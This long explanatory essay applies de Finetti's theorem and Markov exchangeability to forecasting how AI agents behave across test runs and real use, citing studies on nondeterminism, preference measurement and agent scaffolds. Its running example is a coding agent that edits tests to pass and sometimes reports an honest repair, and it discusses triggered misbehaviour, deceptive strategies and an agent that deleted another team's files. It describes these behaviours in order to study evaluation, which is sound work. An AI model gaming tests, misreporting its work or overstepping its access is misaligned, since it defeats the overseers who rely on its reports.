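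The proof, outlined in the 2014 paper by Fortini and Petrone, reduces the problem to ordinary exchangeability. If the series starts at 0, it can be cut into blocks just before every return to 0, so the record 0110010 becomes 011, 0, 01 and 0. Every block starts with 0, so swapping two complete blocks leaves all the transition counts unchanged. Markov exchangeability therefore makes the blocks exchangeable. If the process is recurrent, there are infinitely many blocks, and by de Finetti's theorem they are i.i.d. given a latent distribution over blocks. The last step is to show that a Markov exchangeable series with i.i.d. blocks must be a Markov chain.

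De Finetti suggested a different route in 1959, and Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues completed it in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains* (2002). The successors of a state are the results that come immediately after each visit to it. In 0000011111, the successors of 0 are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and those of 1 are 1, 1, 1, 1. The process is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains if and only if the successors are partially exchangeable, meaning that reordering the successors within each state's list does not change the probabilities. The theorem needs no separate assumption about recurrence, because partially exchangeable successors already imply it.

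The successor lists also make the judgement easier to examine. Fortini and colleagues consider it reasonable when the previous outcome is relevant to each observation, but time order is irrelevant among observations with the same previous outcome. A tester could apply this to the steps of an episode by listing what the coding agent did after each failed test, with 0 for an honest repair and 1 for editing the tests. If the agent tried three more honest repairs and then edited the tests, the list is 0, 0, 0, 1. The judgement requires 1, 0, 0, 0 to have been just as probable. Anyone who thinks that repeated failure drives the agent to cheat would consider it less probable, and for them the steps are not a mixture of recurrent Markov chains with these states.

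Real series are finite, and the theorem has a version for them. *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) covers a Markov exchangeable series of $n$ results that is also stationary, meaning its probabilities don't depend on when one starts watching. Any $k$ consecutive results, for $k$ less than $n$, are then nearly a mixture of Markov chains. Stationarity is a strong condition for an AI agent, because it fails if the agent becomes more likely to cheat as the runs go on.

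### A switch that never reverses

The theorem requires recurrence to exclude systems that behave well for a while and then misbehave forever. Suppose the first run is clean, and that once the coding agent has edited the tests, it edits them on every later run. Every possible record then consists of some 0s followed by 1s, such as 0001111, which has two transitions from 0 to 0, one from 0 to 1 and three from 1 to 1. No other record that starts at 0 has the same counts, because without a transition from 1 to 0, all the 0s must come first.

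Markov exchangeability only requires that different records with equal counts have equal probability. Here no two different records have equal counts, so the tester can hold any beliefs about when the switch will come. For example, the tester could be certain that it will come on run 500, or on a prime-numbered run.

A mixture of Markov chains is far more restrictive. If the chance of switching after a clean run is $\theta_0$, the first edit comes on run $t$ with probability

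$$(1-\theta_0)^{t-2}\,\theta_0$$

for $t = 2, 3, \dots$ This is a geometric distribution, in which the risk of a switch is the same on every run that follows a clean one. A tester who doesn't know $\theta_0$ mixes several geometric distributions, and then each clean run makes the smaller values of $\theta_0$ more credible. If the present forecast of a switch is $m$ and the tester's beliefs about $\theta_0$ have variance $v$, one more clean run lowers the forecast by exactly

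$$\frac{v}{1-m}$$

The variance can't be negative, so the risk can fall or stay level as clean runs accumulate, but it can never rise.

A switch fixed at run 500 has zero risk of occurring through run 499 and a risk of one at run 500, so no mixture of Markov chains can describe it. The same is true of less artificial beliefs. A tester might be sure that a switch will come by run 1,000 and consider every run from 2 to 1,000 equally likely. The chance of a switch on the next run would then rise from 1 in 999 at the start to 1 in 10 after 990 clean runs. An agent's risk could rise this way if its notes slowly filled the available space and eventually displaced an instruction to leave the tests alone.

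Suppose an agent is certain to start editing the tests at run 500, and a tester uses the uniform priors from the table. After 499 clean runs, the tester has grown steadily more confident that the agent won't edit the tests, and puts the chance of an edit on the next run at 1 in 500. An exchangeable forecast is no better, at 1 in 501. Tracking transitions helps only after the switch. By run 510 the agent has edited the tests eleven times in a row, and the forecast that tracks transitions gives an 11/12 chance of an edit on run 511. The exchangeable forecast gives only 12/512, or about 2%, because it still averages over the clean runs.

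Those uniform priors also rule out a permanent switch, because they give zero probability to $\theta_1 = 1$, the value at which an edit always follows an edit. A tester who uses them is certain that the agent will eventually have another clean run, just as the uniform prior in the ordinary theorem makes a tester certain that a clean agent will eventually cheat. Putting some prior weight on exactly $\theta_1 = 1$ allows for a permanent switch, but it doesn't allow the risk of one to rise.

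Fortini and colleagues use an example to show that Markov exchangeability is weaker than partial exchangeability of the successors. A process follows either 0, 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1, 0, with equal probability, and then stays in state 2 forever. The two paths have the same transition counts and the same probability, so the process is Markov exchangeable. On the first path, the successors of 0 are 1, 0, 2. Reordering them as 1, 2, 0 gives an impossible history, because the process never leaves state 2. The successors are not partially exchangeable in the example of the switch at run 500 either. There, the successors of 0 are 498 clean runs and then an edit, and moving the edit earlier in the list would put the switch before run 500.

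Without recurrence, a Markov exchangeable process can be a mixture of several kinds of process, which Fortini and Petrone list in their 2014 paper. Some are recurrent chains. Others start with a string of states they never revisit and then continue as a recurrent chain, like the switch at run 500, which starts with 499 clean runs. Others never settle into any set of states, which can happen if the tester defines the states too finely. For example, if a state were the full text of an episode so far, no state could occur twice, because every step makes the text longer. Each set of transition counts would then belong to a single path, so any beliefs about the agent would satisfy Markov exchangeability, and judging the process to be Markov exchangeable would not help with forecasting.

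This is a problem for the agent that cheats after repeated failures. Adding the number of failed tests to the state accounts for the trend, but that number only goes up during an episode, so the agent never returns to a state it has left. The tester needs another way to observe the same state repeatedly.

### Restarts and lasting memory

Restarting the agent before each episode makes the episodes exchangeable. The tester wipes the agent's memory, restores the task files, and gives the agent the same prompt with a new random seed. One step may strongly affect the next within an episode, but nothing carries over between episodes. Each episode is therefore a fresh draw from the same unknown distribution over whole transcripts. If each episode gets a single score, such as 1 if the agent edited the tests at any point, the scores are exchangeable too.

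Resetting the agent before each episode resembles the proof of the Markov theorem, where returns to the starting state cut the series into exchangeable blocks. A recurrent process returns to its start by itself, but a tester can also reset a process that would never return. The tester can then observe a permanent switch repeatedly. If the agent starts editing tests at step 500 of every episode, twenty episodes of 600 steps will all show the switch at that step, and the tester can forecast it for the next episode without a Markov assumption. Twenty episodes cut off at step 400 will show no test editing. They will also be exchangeable, but only with other episodes of 400 steps.

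The tester can treat a conversation with several tasks the same way. If users typically give the agent ten tasks in a row, the tester can run the entire conversation 100 times, starting fresh each time. The 100 results on the tenth task are exchangeable, even though the ten results within a single conversation aren't. Those 100 results are the relevant evidence for how the agent will behave on a tenth task, whereas 100 runs of that task alone would be evidence of how it behaves when the task comes first.

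A restart works only if it undoes everything that could influence the next run. It has to clear the agent's notes and conversation history, but also reverse any changes to files and stop any programs the agent left running. Gray Swan's agent, for example, deleted 9,100 megabytes of another team's files. If the testers hadn't restored those files, the next run would have started with more free space, and the agent might have had no reason to delete anything.

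Restarts can also distinguish the two agents that a single series could not. Suppose the agent with the urn-like memory starts with one ball of each kind. If the tester wipes its memory before every run, the agent always draws from the same two balls, so it edits the tests in about half of the runs. The agent with a fixed but unknown rate keeps that rate whether or not the tester wipes its memory.

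Wiping the agent's memory between episodes is the wrong procedure if the agent will keep its memory in use, because the wiped episodes would be exchangeable with one another but not with the runs being forecast. Suppose the agent sometimes discovers a way to make the tests pass by editing them, writes the method down, and never deletes a note. Its memory has two states, without the note and with it, and the change from the first to the second is permanent, so one agent run 1,000 times in a row can make this change at most once. The tester would learn a lot about how the agent behaves after the discovery but very little about how soon such discoveries happen.

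The remedy is to treat an agent's whole history as the trial. With the same 1,000 runs, the tester could start 20 copies of the agent, each with its own empty memory, and let each complete 50 runs. The 20 histories are exchangeable even though the runs within each one aren't. If none of the copies edits the tests, a uniform prior on the share of copies that would edit them within their first 50 runs gives a 1/22 chance that a new copy will do so. This is a weaker assurance than if all 1,000 runs were exchangeable, when the rule of succession would give a 1/1,002 chance for the next run. It also applies only to the first 50 runs, so a forecast for run 51 needs a further assumption about how the risk changes over time.

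The copies must also have separate memories. If they write to a shared file, a note from any copy can affect all the others, and the tester again has only a single history.

Some systems also change their own weights or settings while people are using or testing them, which machine-learning researchers call test-time adaptation. A monitor for such a system may track a series of scores and raise an alarm when they stop looking exchangeable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the exchangeability assumption when the monitored system produces the scores itself. Even if the incoming data are exchangeable, each adaptation can change the scores that later data receive. The scores can then stop being exchangeable without any change in the outside world, so an alarm doesn't show whether the world or the system changed.

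### Exchangeability within one context

Running trials in one conversation would be less of a problem if a language model's outputs did not depend on the order of its earlier ones. Researchers have studied whether they do by treating a model's successive outputs within one context, the text from which it computes its next token, as a series of trials.

Suppose a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to successive symbols gives a probability for every string. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call the transformer in-context exchangeable if these string probabilities define an exchangeable series. They call it in-context $k$-Markov exchangeable if the probabilities satisfy the weaker symmetry for blocks of $k$ symbols.

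Fortini and Petrone give two conditions on step-by-step predictions that are together equivalent to exchangeability. First, the prediction for the next result must not depend on the order of the earlier results. Second, given any earlier results, the next two must be equally probable in either order, so 01 has the same probability as 10. For 0/1 results, the second condition is equivalent to the martingale property, which means that a forecaster expects their next forecast to equal their current one on average.

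The rule of succession has this property. After two 1s in three trials it gives 3/5 for the next. If the next result is a 1 the forecast rises to 2/3, and if it is a 0 the forecast falls to 1/2. The average is

$$\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac35$$

If a model copies its own recent output too readily, its forecast might rise from 0.6 to 0.8 after a 1 and fall to 0.5 after a 0. Its average forecast after one trial would be 0.68. The model would become more confident of 1s, on average, by reading its own samples, which give it no new information. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) calls this kind of drift incoherent. To test for it, an experimenter can generate many independent continuations of the same history and check whether the average change in the prediction is zero. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*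 (2026) sets up this test for transformers that choose among actions with uncertain rewards.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, first tested large language models for the martingale property, and the models failed. Every exchangeable series has this property, so those models were not in-context exchangeable. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out an exact match with Bayesian forecasting, but notes that a model's predictions can still be close to the Bayesian ones. It proposes measuring the gap by how much accuracy the model's predictions lose, instead of asking only whether exchangeability holds.

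Two papers from July 2026 study small transformers for which the right answer is known. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) train transformers on artificial sequences. For each sequence, a program draws a hidden rate from a prior and then generates the sequence using that rate. A transformer with enough capacity and training would make exactly the Bayesian forecasts for that prior. A real one only comes close, so Aswadi, Ma and Wei ask which prior its predictions imply.

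Their method relies on the observed frequency converging to $\theta$ in an exchangeable series. They let the transformer continue a sequence with its own samples for a long time, record the share of 1s, and repeat this many times. The distribution of these shares approximates the posterior implied by the transformer's predictions, or the prior if the transformer started with no results. In one test, a transformer trained with a uniform prior received 32 results, of which 5 were 1s. The exact posterior is a Beta distribution with $a=6$ and $b=28$, and the distribution of shares closely matched it.

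The main experiments covered urns with twelve colours, regression problems with eight coefficients, and Markov chains with ten states. For the chains, the hidden quantity was a table of 100 transition probabilities, which the experimenters recovered by counting transitions in the transformer's output. They varied how many hidden tasks the training data contained. With only eight urns, eight regression problems or four Markov chains, the recovered prior matched the short list of training tasks, though less clearly for the chains. With many more tasks, the recovered posteriors moved towards the broader distribution from which the experimenters had drawn the list. With intermediate numbers of tasks, such as 32 urns, the transformer approximated the broader distribution partway through training and the specific list later.

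These matches are good evidence that the transformers had learned approximately the right distributions of rates. They are weaker evidence of exchangeability, which Aswadi and colleagues say they did not verify. A transformer that always produced its 1s before its 0s, but in the right proportions, would give the same distribution for the share of 1s when starting with no earlier results. A more direct test would present the same 32 results in several orders and compare the next predictions. In the regression experiment, the recovered posterior matched neither candidate when the prompt came from outside the training tasks. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the transformer had departed from both candidates or its output had violated the method's conditions.

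Baker and colleagues applied the same method to two transformers, one trained on i.i.d. 0/1 sequences with rates drawn from a Beta prior with $a=b=1/2$, and the other on 0/1 sequences from two-state Markov chains. For each, they generated 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols and compared the implied prior with the exact one. To see how much error came from sampling, they also ran the procedure on the exact Bayesian forecasts. Longer sequences reduce the sampling error but not the gap between a trained transformer and the ideal forecaster.

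The gap can persist in models used in practice, such as TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN was trained on exchangeable data, but studies reviewed by Aswadi and colleagues found that it fails the martingale test. One of those studies found that it also departed from a weaker version of the condition, although the uncertainty estimates derived from its predictions were still stable and covered the true values about as often as they should. There is even less reason to expect language models to satisfy the symmetry, because word order matters in the text they learn from. Baker and colleagues expect real-world transformers to fit the idealised picture loosely at best.

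## What does the latent parameter stand for in a trained model?

In an infinite exchangeable series of runs, $\theta$ is the long-run share of runs that contain a test edit. This describes what $\theta$ predicts, but it doesn't explain why $\theta$ is 3% for one coding agent and 30% for another. $\theta$ might be a probability that the weights and the sampler determine for one prompt, an average over many prompts, a trait of the model that appears however one measures it, or a disposition to act in certain ways under certain conditions. These can have different values for the same agent, and a disposition may not reduce to one number.

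### The sampling probability at one prompt

The simplest case has one prompt $x$, fixed weights and a fixed sampler. Let $y$ be a complete output, such as the full text of an episode, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the agent produces it. Let $b(y)$ be 1 if the output contains a test edit and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of an edit on any one run is then

$$\theta(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, b(y)$$

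Suppose that only three outputs are possible:

| Output | Probability | $b(y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function | 0.70 | 0 |
| Edits the tests and admits it | 0.05 | 1 |
| Edits the tests and reports an honest repair | 0.25 | 1 |

Adding the last two probabilities gives $\theta(x) = 0.30$. If the tester scored false reports instead of test edits, the same weights and prompt would give 0.25, so $\theta(x)$ depends on which behaviour the tester scores as well as on the agent.

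If each run uses a fresh random seed, the runs are independent and each produces an edit with probability $\theta(x)$, so $\theta(x)$ is the latent parameter of the series. Kher and colleagues define their per-prompt rates this way. They note that anyone who could list every output with its probability would know $\theta(x)$ exactly. That list would be far too long to compile, since even twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{100}$ different texts. The tester therefore has to estimate $\theta(x)$ from runs, even though the weights, prompt and sampler already determine it.

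For an agent, $p(y \mid x)$ also covers whatever the computer sends back. If a test sometimes times out because the machine is slow, the agent may take a different path for reasons unrelated to token sampling. The judge can add randomness too. Kher and colleagues point out that with a random judge, $\theta$ describes the whole evaluation pipeline and not the system alone. Suppose the judge catches 80% of edits and wrongly reports one in 5% of clean runs. The measured rate then converges to

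$$0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.275$$

and more runs with the same judge will never bring it to 0.30.

Changing the sampler changes $\theta(x)$ even more. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so without other sources of variation the agent gives the same output every time and $\theta(x)$ is either 0 or 1. Kher and colleagues compared one such run per prompt with repeated runs at temperature 1. On GAIA, the set of web-search questions, the agent answered 63% correctly at temperature 0 but averaged about 54% at temperature 1. On the 15 household tasks in ALFWorld, it failed four at temperature 0 but completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 runs each at temperature 1. A run at temperature 0 therefore poorly predicts how an agent will perform when people use it at temperature 1.

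### Why results vary at temperature 0

In practice, outputs often differ even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, were identical in all 1,000 responses. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". A tester checking for the date of birth would have recorded 1,000 identical results, while one checking whether the answer names Queens at that point would have recorded a rate of 99.2%.

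The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up the numbers for each request. This changes the tokens' scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can affect which one comes first, and the rest of the text may then differ. When the experimenters used routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with them instead of 26.

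Thinking Machines points out that the server would return the same outputs again if it received exactly the same set of requests. It looks random to each user because the load from other users keeps changing. If $q(s)$ is the probability of load $s$, and $\theta(x,s)$ is the rate of edits under that load, the rate over a long period is

$$\theta(x) = \sum_s q(s)\,\theta(x,s)$$

At temperature 0, $\theta(x,s)$ could be 0 when the server is quiet and 1 when it is busy. A tester who sent 100 requests while the server was quiet might get 100 clean runs and learn almost nothing about what happens when it is busy. Server load matters much less at temperature 1, where a tiny change in a token's score changes its probability only slightly.

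Rounding can also change safety results. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated their tests of small language models at temperature 0. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, and the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so the average refusal rates hardly moved. The researchers trace the variation to the make-up of the batches.

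A flip rate doesn't determine the rates for individual prompts. If a prompt has refusal rate $\theta$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$. A 4.3% flip rate could mean that the model refuses half the time on 8.6% of the prompts and never changes its decision on the rest. It could also mean that the model departs from its usual decision about 2.2% of the time on every prompt. Only further repetitions of the same prompts can distinguish these cases.

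### An average over many prompts

A developer usually wants to know how often the agent will edit tests across all the tasks that users give it. If $D(x)$ is the probability that the next prompt is $x$, this rate is

$$\theta_D = \sum_x D(x)\,\theta(x)$$

When every run in a series starts with a new prompt drawn from the distribution $D$, the latent parameter depends on both the agent and $D$, so it can change while the weights stay the same.

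Suppose agent A edits the tests in 30% of runs on ambiguous tasks and 2% of runs on precise ones, and agent B does so in 12% and 6%.

| Share of tasks that are ambiguous | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 16% | 9% |
| 90% | 27.2% | 11.4% |

Agent A edits tests less often than agent B when fewer than about 18% of the tasks are ambiguous, and more often otherwise. We therefore can't say which agent cheats more without specifying the tasks.

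One could instead look for something about a model that persists when the prompt changes. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing the values that language models display, includes an experiment that scored all 25 combinations of five models and five persona instructions, such as utilitarian, empathetic and corporate. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model explained the other 21%. *EigenBench* takes the 21% as evidence that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts. The split depends on the choice of personas, because five similar personas would have left a larger share to the model. The two figures also add up to 100%, so they must include any variance that comes from a particular model responding unusually to a particular persona.

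### A trait that survives a change of test

Psychologists infer a trait such as anxiety from several different tests, and give less weight to a result that appears in only one. A corresponding trait in the coding agent might be a general tendency to cheat, which would affect how often it edits tests, copies answers or misreports its work. This tendency would have to persist when the tester changes the task, the tools or the scoring.

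Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested preferences in this way. Some researchers ask language models what they prefer in order to study whether the models could have interests of their own, and their results disagree. In August 2026 Hung put the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and losing memory between conversations, to eight models through five instruments. An instrument here is a format for the question:

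- One instrument asked the model to choose between two outcomes.
- Another asked it to predict a choice it was about to make.
- Two offered points at an increasing cost and recorded where the model stopped, with the cost given in numbers in one version and in words in the other.
- The last asked how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

Each model answered every question five times, for a total of 11,400 scored responses. If the answers reflected stable preferences, a model would rank the outcomes in much the same way whichever instrument Hung used. Hung divided the variance in the scores among its possible sources:

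| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Instrument and outcome in combination | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome in combination | 2.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome in combination | 18.6% |
| Repeated runs | 31.1% |

Only the third and fourth rows measure how models differ in their preferences. The 2.7% persists across instruments, while the 18.6% depends on the instrument used. The headline figure of 87.6%, calculated before rounding, is the instrument-dependent share of the variance between models. The same part makes up a much smaller share of all the variance in the answers.

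Noise could produce some apparent dependence on the instrument. To measure this, Hung generated 200 artificial datasets of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences. The share averaged 27.8%, stayed below 36.5% in 95% of the datasets and never exceeded 44.2%, so noise of this kind can't account for 87.6%.

The result covers only five of the eight models. The calculation needs a score in every cell, so Hung excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero whenever its answer could be scored. Hermes often reached the length limit before answering. These gaps aren't random, so the excluded models might have given a different result. Among the remaining five, the estimate stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that suited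 one of the instruments poorly.

Hung also rescaled each model's scores within each instrument, which removes any overall difference between models, so the study can't show whether one model is generally more willing than another to accept these outcomes. All the responses came through one service, in one language, in under two hours.

Repeating the same questions would do little to reveal a model's stable preferences. For $m$ instruments and $r$ runs with each, Hung measures reliability as the share of variance in a model's average profile that belongs to the stable part:

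$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963/m + 0.3279/(mr)}$$

The three numbers are the variances of the stable part, the part that depends on the instrument, and the repeated runs. One run with one instrument gives a reliability of 0.05. Unlimited runs with the same instrument would raise it only to 0.12. With five runs per instrument, five instruments give 0.35, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38.

The estimate of 38 assumes that new instruments would be exchangeable with the old ones, but the five in the study were not all alike. Scores from direct choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, so they hardly count as separate instruments. The two versions with increasing costs correlated at 0.86. Direct choices and costs given in words correlated at −0.29, although Hung couldn't rule out an error in the wording of one question. Another instrument much like an existing one would add little,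 but one of a new type might add a lot.

Some preferences were more like traits than others, which a single average over the 15 outcomes would hide. On human oversight, differences between models had a reliability of 0.89 with five instruments and five runs. Hung found no stable difference between models on four other outcomes, including deletion of a model's weights and loss of its memory.

### The model and its scaffold

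The trait question also arises for agents. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives a language model its tools, keeps track of its work and turns its text into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as different models. They expressed the log-odds of success on each run as a sum of terms for the benchmark, task, model, scaffold and their combinations. The term for the model alone is a trait in the sense that it stays the same across tasks and scaffolds.

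In checks that refitted the statistical model with parts of the data left out, this term accounted for only about 3.3% of the variance. Scaffolds accounted for 2.0% on their own and 5.2% through their effect on particular tasks, compared with 0.3% for the effect of models on particular tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks and between benchmarks accounted for well over half of the variance. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent completes without making it much better or worse overall.

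Hardy and colleagues then calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $n$ tasks and $m$ scaffolds, the reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n + \sigma_{MS}^2/m + \sigma_e^2/(nm)}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the model term, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ are the variances for combinations of model with task and model with scaffold, and $\sigma_e^2$ is what remains. Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except $\sigma_{MS}^2/m$, which only more scaffolds can reduce.

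On the nine benchmarks, this reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. When Hardy and colleagues instead ranked complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Scores on that benchmark are good evidence about particular systems but provide very little about the models inside them.

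These estimates rest on only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and most scaffolds appeared on a single benchmark, so the effect of any one scaffold is uncertain. There is some evidence that the model term measures something real. Hardy and colleagues compared its ranking of models with results from four other benchmarks and found a mean rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by average score. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, too few to establish that the model term has the higher correlation on any one benchmark.

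Success on tasks reflects ability, and a tendency to cheat might depend on the scaffold more or less strongly than ability does. Still, a rate of test editing measured with one scaffold is primarily a rate for that combination of model and scaffold. This is no problem for a company that will use the same combination, but if a company builds its own scaffold, its runs will be of a different kind from those already measured.

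### Behaving well unless something happens

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition because it concerns what the glass would do under a triggering condition, in this case a blow. Packing the glass in foam may stop it from breaking without making it less fragile. They call this kind of interference a mask.

Some philosophers understand beliefs and desires in the same way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether agents built on language models can have mental states, calls this view dispositionalism, on which wanting something means having suitable dispositions across a range of actual and possible circumstances. On this view, what the coding agent wants consists partly in what it would do in situations nobody has tried.

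Suppose the coding agent never edits the tests unless twenty honest repairs have failed, and then always does. Suppose too that twenty failures occur in 5% of runs. A second agent edits the tests in 5% of runs regardless of how the repairs go. Both have $\theta = 0.05$, and every record of 0s and 1s is equally probable for both of them. The agents come apart when the tasks change:

| How often twenty repairs fail | Agent with the trigger | Agent without it |
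|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 5% |
| In 5% of runs | 5% | 5% |
| In half of runs | 50% | 5% |

Describing the first agent takes at least two rates, 0 without the trigger and 1 with it. A tester who suspects the trigger can record whether it occurred in each run and treat runs with and without it as two kinds, as in partial exchangeability. But if the trigger never occurred, the forecast for runs with the trigger depends entirely on the prior.

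Masks cause the opposite problem by keeping $\theta$ low while the disposition remains. If the test files are read-only, the coding agent can't edit them however often it tries. Counting attempted edits as well as successful ones would distinguish this agent from one that doesn't try. Instructions can also act as masks. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions greatly reduced the overall cheating rate without changing any model's weights. The models kept whatever tendencies produced the higher rate, so it would probably return if the instructions were left out.

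Even two agents with the same rate in every situation observed so far may have reached it by different mechanisms. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's idea of character to language models, lists several possible sources of the same compliant answer, including a stable representation of the relevant value, a reaction to signs of being evaluated, and a deceptive strategy.

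In de Finetti's representation, the trials are i.i.d. given $\theta$, so $\theta$ alone determines the probability of every possible record of scores. If two mechanisms have the same $\theta$, scores from further trials in the same series can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Full transcripts contain more information, and a tester might find that one agent considers editing the tests and decides against it while the other never mentions the tests. But two mechanisms could also produce the same distribution of transcripts, and then the tester would have to change the prompt or the agent itself to tell them apart. *Functional Emotion Without Character* recommends altering the internal representations that might produce the behaviour and observing the effect.

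A tester who only wants to forecast the next run under the same conditions can ignore the mechanism. It matters when someone gives the agent a new tool, retrains it or moves it to other work, because agents that had the same $\theta$ before the change may respond to it differently.

### Chance or a tool for forecasting?

The philosophical dispute about $\theta$ is older than language models. Many people would say that a bent coin has some real chance of landing heads, whatever anyone believes about it. According to *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), de Finetti denied that objective probabilities exist, although he did not reject objectivity in general. He saw $\theta$ only as a tool for forecasting.

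In a passage in Bayesian Spectacles' *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, the mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms explain that this view is workable because people with exchangeable beliefs reason just as they would about a coin with an unknown bias. They can therefore use the same mathematics even if they think chance does not exist. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, traces the underlying idea to David Hume, who held that we project our beliefs onto the world when we speak of chance. Schwarz adds that the view is popular among some statisticians and philosophers but that most have not accepted it.

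The theorem doesn't refute objective chance. Herrmann argues in *Chance is in the map not the territory* that the theorem only shows we can do without chance, and acknowledges that some versions of quantum mechanics make chance a fundamental part of the world.

The philosopher David Lewis did believe in objective chance, and connected it to belief through what he called the Principal Principle. Someone who knows that the chance of an edit is $\theta$, and has no better information about how the run will turn out, should believe to degree $\theta$ that there will be an edit:

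$$P(X_i = 1 \mid \text{the chance is } \theta) = \theta$$

If the runs are independent given the chance, and $F$ describes the tester's beliefs about the chance, then averaging over $F$ gives de Finetti's formula again. A follower of Lewis and a follower of de Finetti who have the same $F$ therefore make the same forecast after every record. They disagree about whether $F$ describes beliefs about a physical quantity or only beliefs about runs. They also learn in the same way. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020), a paper on probability in quantum mechanics, notes that anyone who follows Lewis's principle becomes increasingly confident, as experiments accumulate, that the objective probability is close to the observed frequency.

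Schwarz also raises a more technical doubt about whether a rational person's beliefs about such a sequence should be exchangeable. He mentions the reply of Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey that weaker symmetries, such as partial exchangeability, can replace full exchangeability.

A language model differs from a coin in a way that bears on this dispute. Nobody can read a coin's chance of heads off the coin, but the program that runs a language model calculates a probability for each token and then draws according to it. For an output made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, with no tools involved,

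$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and summing over the outputs with $b(y)=1$ gives $\theta(x)$. In this respect the model resembles an urn of unknown composition more than it resembles a coin, because someone could in principle open it and count.

Counting is sometimes practical. Suppose that whether the coding agent edits the tests depends entirely on one token near the start of its output, and that the program gives the dishonest choice a probability of 2%. A tester who sees only the scores has a 13% chance of getting 100 clean runs. After those runs, a tester who started with a uniform prior would put the chance of an edit on the next run at just under 1%. A tester who reads the token's probability would put it at 2% both before the first run and after the hundredth.

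Lewis and de Finetti could both accept that forecast. A follower of de Finetti can treat the number in the program as an observable fact, like the number of balls in an urn. The tester adopts it as their own probability because they have no reason to expect one random seed more than another.

The number is less clearly a chance in Lewis's sense. An ordinary random number generator is a deterministic program, so the seed determines every draw. Lewis held that in a deterministic world the only chances are 0 and 1. Someone who knew the seed, the weights, the prompt and the server's load could work out whether the next run will contain an edit, and for that person 2% would be the wrong forecast. For everyone else, 2% is the share of possible seeds that lead to an edit. Some computers take their seeds from physical noise, which might involve real chance, but the scores would look the same either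 way.

The sampler's probabilities also apply to one prompt at a time. A tester can learn from them how likely the agent is to edit the tests on a given ambiguous task, but not how likely the next user is to send an ambiguous task.

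## Do tests tell us about behaviour in real use?

Even a tester who knew exactly which tasks users send would normally run them in a copy of the users' environment, with invented files and nobody depending on the result. If the coding agent behaves differently there, a long test record with no failures may be poor evidence of how it will behave for customers. Test runs and real runs are then two kinds of trial, like runs of two different prompts, and the forecast for real use depends on how closely the tester thinks the two kinds are connected.

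### A floor under the forecast

Suppose the tester is 95% sure that the agent edits tests at one rate $\theta$ in both settings. The other 5% goes to the possibility that the two rates are unrelated, so that neither carries information about the other. All the rates have uniform priors. After $n$ clean tests and no real runs,

$$P(\text{edit in the first real run}) = 0.95\cdot\frac{1}{n+2} + 0.05\cdot\frac{1}{2}$$

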